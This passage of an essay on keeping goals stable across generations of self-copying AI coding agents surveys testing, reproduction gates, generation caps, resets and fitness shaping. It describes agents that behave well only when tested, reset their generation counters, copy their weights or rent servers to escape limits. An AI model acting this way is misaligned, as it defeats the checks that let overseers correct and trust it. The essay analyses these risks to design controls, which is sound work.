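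If a successor completes a thousand test jobs without breaking the rule, we can be 95% confident that it breaks the rule in fewer than about 0.3% of such jobs. At 10,000 jobs a year, that could still mean up to about 30 breaches. The estimate applies only to jobs like those in the test. A successor may behave differently at work if it meets a new kind of backup system or recognises the test, as Ofria's digital organisms in effect did.

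Forethought suggests using testers at least as capable as the system under test, because they would notice any clue that could reveal the test to it. This is harder if each generation is meant to be more capable than the last. As a partial solution, Forethought proposes making each new system only slightly stronger and having several testers with more computing time examine it.

Even capable testers can't stage some situations. Multiplying two very large prime numbers is easy, but finding them from their product can be infeasible. A system could behave well until someone shows it the two factors of a particular number, and then misbehave. Testers who don't know the factors can't produce that input, but the system can recognise it at once by multiplying them. Forethought proposes supervising a system whenever it meets a kind of input that nobody could test, and inspecting its internal computations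 for signs that it is trying to tell whether it is being tested. Such inspection depends on better tools for interpreting models.

A difference in behaviour still has to be judged, since a successor that reads the rule more strictly than the founder may have drifted or may have understood it better. Forethought suggests starting many fresh copies of the original system and giving each the same evidence in a different order. If they all reject the successor's choice, the successor has probably departed from the founder's goal. If their answers depend on the order, the stored goal doesn't settle the question, even when copied perfectly.

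## Controlling which agents reproduce

Even if every copy is perfect, agents with the founder's goal can become a minority if other agents leave more successors. People can prevent this by deciding which agents reproduce. Researchers disagree about how firmly people hold that power over AI and how long they will keep it.

### Is AI wild or domesticated?

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will favour selfish AI, meaning AI that pursues its own interests with little regard for people. Companies and governments adopt whichever agents work best, and those are generally the ones with weaker constraints. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. Once agents have run for months without needing correction, their owners stop checking them to save money. A developer can't prevent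 this by building a considerate agent, because someone else will build a less considerate one that outcompetes it.

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks conflates two meanings of natural selection. They agree that AI development shows variation, heredity and differences in fitness, but so does dog breeding, and breeders have produced meek, obedient dogs by keeping aggressive ones from reproducing. Selection tends to favour selfishness when nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard today's AI is domesticated. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. An AI that began copying itself without supervision would go feral, like a farm animal that escapes and chooses its own mates.

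Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. Growers who knew nothing about genes sometimes ended up with poisonous potatoes, and developers who can't see how their models work may also produce harmful traits by accident. Boudry and Friederich claim only that a competitive market needn't produce agents that seek power or resist being switched off. In one of their examples, airlines competed for passengers who cared about safety, and flying became much safer. Regulation helped too, and they concede that AI is harder to regulate because it can fail in many more ways.

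Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make nearly the same distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios, but they doubt that breeders can keep control. People bred animals and plants for traits that had no effect on who controlled whom, such as fur colour or the taste of milk. AI developers select for intelligence, which also makes a system better at deceiving people and escaping control, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Müller and colleagues therefore propose letting systems reproduce only with permission, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection so that deception brings no advantage. They want human control over reproduction to be central and complete.

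Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that chess programs have long surpassed the best players without becoming harder to control. This comparison is limited because a chess program can act only on the board, while a coding agent can run commands and use passwords. Boudry has a better answer to the worry that many people, some with bad intentions, now breed AI. Thousands of uncoordinated breeders also produced our dogs and crops, and their varied tastes make it less likely that all lineages end up the same. However, separate breeders can still share a tendency. Thousands of developers on Hugging Face independently changed their models' licences, mostly to less restrictive ones.

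Müller and colleagues published their April 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and in July the journal published a short commentary by Boudry with a reply. Boudry calls their assessment of how close the danger is "overstated". In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding can go wrong even under human control. Breeders can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures, just as a thousand clean test jobs can't rule out an occasional breach of the customer-data rule.

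Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders selected by outward traits for millennia without knowing the underlying genetics. That is true, but a digital agent, unlike a dog, could be copied a million times within a day, along with any hidden defect.

The two sides also disagree about what current systems show. Müller and colleagues point to models that have copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. These abilities didn't evolve, but they could start an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that AI systems have only narrow, context-dependent goals and no impulse to preserve themselves. Heylighen (2026) likewise argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models take their goals from users' prompts. This is good reason to doubt that today's models are plotting to survive, but weaker reason to expect a lineage to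 keep its goal, because selection doesn't require a wish to spread. For example, the agents that read the customer-data rule loosely became the majority by closing more tickets.

The two sides are closer on policy than their argument makes them seem. Müller and colleagues want to regulate for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry answers that caution also does harm, and cites the deaths from air pollution that followed when countries avoided nuclear power. But he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and he and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that feral AI could be a grave danger.

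A ban needs a test for when a system has become a self-replicating one. Rana and Singh suggest checking for five properties:

- The system can create new instances by itself.
- Prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next.
- Something changes what persists, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
- Rewards, benchmarks or the market favour some variants over others.
- The system can reach the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud account.

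The coding agents in the running example have all five. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of the ones they list are prohibitions or requirements, such as bans on agents renting cloud servers independently or deploying themselves without supervision. They don't say how much persistence or variation would be too much.

### Approval before each reproduction

The most direct control is a gate, a check outside the agent that each new instance must pass before it can run. A gate could use Rana and Singh's proposal for signed and revocable agent variants. The company's servers would run only instances with a valid signature, and the company could withdraw the signature later. A gate affects selection when it rejects some variants more often than others. It also affects transmission if it rejects successors that don't match the founder.

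A gate can help without being perfect. The loose readers leave 10% more successors than the strict ones, so a gate that rejects more than one in eleven of their successors will wipe out the advantage. The harder problem is a loose reader that behaves strictly whenever someone tests it. Suppose the gate rejects half the successors of openly loose readers and none of the others:

| Type of agent | Successors without a gate | Successors with the gate |
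|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Openly loose | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| Loose, but strict in tests | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Hiding the loose reading brings no benefit without a gate. With the gate, loose agents that hide it leave twice as many successors as openly loose ones, and would leave a hundred times as many if the gate caught 99% of openly loose successors. Müller and colleagues expect any imperfect control to favour agents that evade it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. A single hidden loose reader among a million agents, if it didn't die out by chance, would need about 145 generations to produce a majority, with or without the gate. But the gate reduces the number of openly loose agents from which a hidden one could arise.

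Ofria's digital organisms got past such a gate by behaving differently in the test environment. Boudry expects this kind of contest to end in a stalemate, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. A stalemate that may be tolerable against intruders is less comfortable when a company relies on the gate to confirm that its own agents can be trusted.

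A gate also fails if an agent can reproduce somewhere else. The company can refuse to sign an instance, but the instance can still run on a rented server that allows unsigned code.

Rana and Singh want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memory, tools, merged models and settings, which would apply the idea of treating variants as genetic material. Records don't stop anything by themselves, but if an auditor found that an agent had lost the customer-data rule in March, the company could use them to trace and revoke every instance descended from it.

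### Limits on numbers and generations

A cap on the number of agents limits the harm a lineage can do, but selection continues under the cap. If a company allows 500 instances and each new one replaces an old one, the faster reproducers still gain a larger share. A very low cap adds random drift. In a population of ten, a single agent with a changed goal has about a 10% chance of eventually replacing all the others, even if the change gives it no advantage.

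A limit on generations works better for preserving a goal, because it restricts both the number of handovers and the number of rounds of selection. Suppose the founder's lineage must stop after five generations. With a 1% chance of losing the rule at each handover, about 95% of the last generation still has it. If 1% of the agents read the rule loosely from the start, their share grows only to 1.6%. The population can still become large under this limit. If each agent can start ten others, the third generation has 1,000 members and the fifth has 100,000.

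The limit has to count generations rather than days. Hendrycks points out that software could pass through several generations in minutes, and that the number of generations matters more to evolution than the time they take.

Both kinds of limit fail if the agents do the counting. The Xerox worms exceeded their limit when a broken network cable split them into two halves that could not detect each other. An agent that reset its generation counter to zero could start a lineage with no limit, and its successors would inherit the altered counter. If one agent escaped a limit of 500 and its lineage doubled each generation, the ninth generation alone would outnumber the 500 agents that stayed within the limit.

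### Resetting copies to a saved state

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a way to keep the values of a large workforce of copies from drifting. The copies would be whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that mimic the behaviour of a human brain. An organisation would save the state of one emulation, put copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect their software. If the state proved trustworthy, the organisation could start any number of copies from it. It would replace each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, before experience could change the copy's values.

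A reset mainly affects transmission, because each new copy is only one handover away from the tested state, however many copies came before it. It also removes selection among the workers, since none of them reproduces.

Suppose a coding agent has a 0.1% chance per hour of work of adopting the loose reading. If the company replaces every agent after eight hours, about 0.4% of agents will have the loose reading at any time. If it leaves them running for 1,000 hours, 63% will have it by the end.

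Experiments with language models suggest that the result depends on how much the reset erases. In Vaid's teams, little of the cheating carried over through notes alone, but several models in the simulated investment firm picked up drift from a predecessor's full record.

Resetting copies also erases what they have learned. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson objects that copies doing different jobs adapt in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge those adaptations into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than the copy that specialises in it. Hanson also doubts that an organisation could easily detect and remove differences in values, because values may not be separate from the rest of a mind.

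For longer jobs, Shulman suggests saving a new state once a copy has learned what the job requires, and starting further copies from there. The new state is a successor of the old one, so the organisation has to test it again. Shulman also suggests training thousands of copies by different methods and building the next template from those that perform best. This reintroduces selection, and if the best performers are the ones that cut corners, every copy of the new template will cut corners too. He warns that fierce competition could force organisations to adopt changes that raise productivity but risk changing the copies' values.

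### Changing what earns a successor

People can change how performance affects reproduction instead of deciding case by case. A company can base fitness on objective tasks, as Harris advises, and also cap it at a level low enough for most agents to reach. Suppose an agent that closes 40 tickets a week gets one successor, and so does an agent that closes 44. Agents that work faster because they read the rule loosely then get no extra successors, so selection stops favoring them.

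But selection doesn't protect the rule either, so faulty handovers can still erode it. The company could change this by making reproduction depend on objective evidence that an agent followed the rule, such as an access log that the agents can't edit. An agent whose account had opened a customer file would get no successor. Objective measures can also have gaps, as the marker test in the Darwin Gödel Machine did. For example, the database's access log wouldn't show that an agent had found customer addresses in an error log.

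Renewing the tests addresses part of this problem. If the company replaces a fifth of its test questions in each generation, a trick that works on one question has about a one-in-three chance of still being useful after five generations. A variant with a 10% advantage needs far longer than that to spread. But a trick that works on every question, such as recognising the test server, stays useful however often the questions change. In Eicher's simulations, new questions clearly helped only in combination with other measures.

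These methods all act on selection, and they become harder to maintain when other organisations don't use them. A company that stops rewarding extra speed may lose customers to one that still does.

### One coordinating authority

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers a population of uploads, which are human minds running as software. Some still spend time on humour, love and play, while others only work. If those that only work reproduce faster, everything the others value may gradually disappear.

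Bostrom doubts that preventing unwanted variants would solve this. As with Forethought's institution, error correction wouldn't stop agents from changing as they learn. Prevention would also come too late if some of the original population already had the unwanted preferences. He therefore proposes changing the fitness function so that agents with the valued traits also reproduce well. He prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban because a ban would also block the most productive uses. In the coding example, a tax that cut the loose readers' successors by one eleventh would cancel their 10% advantage.

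A single country or company that controls which of its agents reproduce puts itself at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies start with equal numbers of agents, and one runs checks that reduce its agents' reproduction by 5% each generation. After 45 generations, the other company has ten times as many agents. Selection now acts on the companies instead of the agents. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code.

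Shulman suggests how rival powers might use a treaty to build an authority that controls which agents reproduce. Each power would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, made from a saved state it had tested. The teams could send only short public messages, and regular resets would erase any secrets they had learned. He also notes that the same techniques could support a permanent totalitarian state. A mistaken authority would be hard to correct, because no competitor would remain to do better.

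Hanson thinks that contracts and property rights could achieve most of the coordination more efficiently than shared values. Aviation offers some support, since national and international regulators made flying safer without a world government. But aeroplanes don't copy themselves. If software can, the country with the weakest rules could supply agents to everyone else.

### Working cells and reproducing cells in Avida

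Animals face a version of the same problem, because most of their cells maintain the body and only a few pass on their genes. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*, Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) tested one explanation for this division with a system based on Avida. According to the dirty work hypothesis, maintaining the body damages genetic material, so evolution favours bodies that spare some cells that work.

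Their world contained 400 groups of programs. Each group started as a single program, called a cell, and could grow to 25 cells through copying. The cells earned resources by performing nine logic functions. When a group had earned enough, the system picked one of its eligible cells at random to found a new group, which replaced another.

The simplest of the nine functions was harmless, but each time a cell performed any of the others, every instruction in its program had a small chance of changing. A cell could also run an instruction that barred it and all its descendants from founding a new group, though they could still produce more workers. No cell ran this instruction at the start.

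The researchers ran 30 populations at each of several damage levels. When work did no damage, barred cells remained uncommon. At a damage level of 0.00075 per instruction, the groups evolved to leave nearly all the damaging work to barred cells, which made up about 72% of all cells and did 99% of that work. The average barred cell performed about 64 damaging functions, compared with 0.6 for the average eligible cell. At that damage level, a program of 100 instructions would have less than a 1% chance of remaining unchanged after a workload of 64, and about a 96% chance after a workload of 0.6.

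Fewer barred cells evolved when damage levels were ten or a hundred times higher. A single damaging function would alter a 100-instruction program more than half the time at the tenfold level and almost always at the hundredfold level. Selection removed cells that performed these functions before any division of labour could develop.

Goldsby and colleagues traced how the division arose at the 0.00075 level. In all 30 populations, eligible cells first began to share the work unequally, and some stayed undamaged because of where they happened to be or because of messages from their neighbours. The cells doing more of the work barred themselves from reproduction only later. To test whether the unequal sharing mattered, the researchers spread the damage evenly among the eligible cells. Barred cells then made up only about 6% of the total.

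A mutant that drops the instruction barring it from reproducing has an immediate advantage, because it might found the next group. The researchers created such defectors in populations that had already evolved the division. The defectors became more common at first and then died out. Groups founded by a defector had no protected cells, so they passed on more damage and lost to groups that kept the division. Selection inside each group also had little time to favor defectors, because every group started from one cell and grew through only a few cell divisions.

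Biologists disagree about how well this protection works in nature. *Rapid Transition towards the Division of Labor via Evolution of Developmental Plasticity*, a study of the same transition, describes two views. One is that cheating does little harm because the cells are nearly identical genetically. The other is that bodies need additional safeguards, such as early separation of the reproductive cells and mutual policing.

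The division let groups do work that would otherwise have been too destructive. In a world where some functions did much more damage than others, 27 of 30 populations evolved working cells, and 24 of those 27 performed the most damaging function. When the researchers removed the option of barring cells from reproducing, only 3 of 30 populations performed that function. But groups with working cells also aged faster. Late in life, they typically gathered resources at 18% of their early rate, compared with 40% for groups that couldn't evolve such cells.

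### Workers that never become parents

A company could impose this division on its agents by keeping a tested parent that does no ordinary work and starting every worker from it. The workers would read untrusted files, respond to customers' ratings and collect notes, then stop without leaving successors. This combines a reset with a limit on generations. It limits transmission because changes acquired at work don't reach the parent, and it limits selection because a worker that closes more tickets doesn't gain any descendants.

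The company would still want to use what the workers learn. Suppose people review the lessons once a month and add the useful ones to the parent, and each update has a 1% chance of losing the customer-data rule. The rule then has about an 89% chance of surviving a year. If each day's agents instead wrote the instructions for the next day's, with the same risk each time, the chance would be under 3%.

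The reviewers have to control every way a worker can influence the parent. A worker's notes can pass on a loose reading of the goal, and so can its work records if the company trains the next parent on them. Choosing the best-performing worker as the next parent would undo the separation between workers and parents, because performance at work would again determine which agents reproduce. If workers can start helpers, the length of the resulting chains also needs a limit, since a long chain of helpers is itself a lineage.

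Defecting agents would be more dangerous than defecting cells. In Avida, defectors lost because their work damaged the code that their descendants needed. An AI agent that escaped and made exact copies of its weights wouldn't suffer this damage, and losing the customer-data rule might even make its descendants faster. The company can't rely on competition between groups to remove such an agent, so it would have to withhold what agents need to reproduce, such as access to the weights and permission to rent servers.

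The division also protects the lineage better than it protects customers. A worker that adopts the loose reading in its sixth hour will have no successors, but it can still open the customer database afterward. The company still needs to block access to that database for accounts that have no reason to use it.
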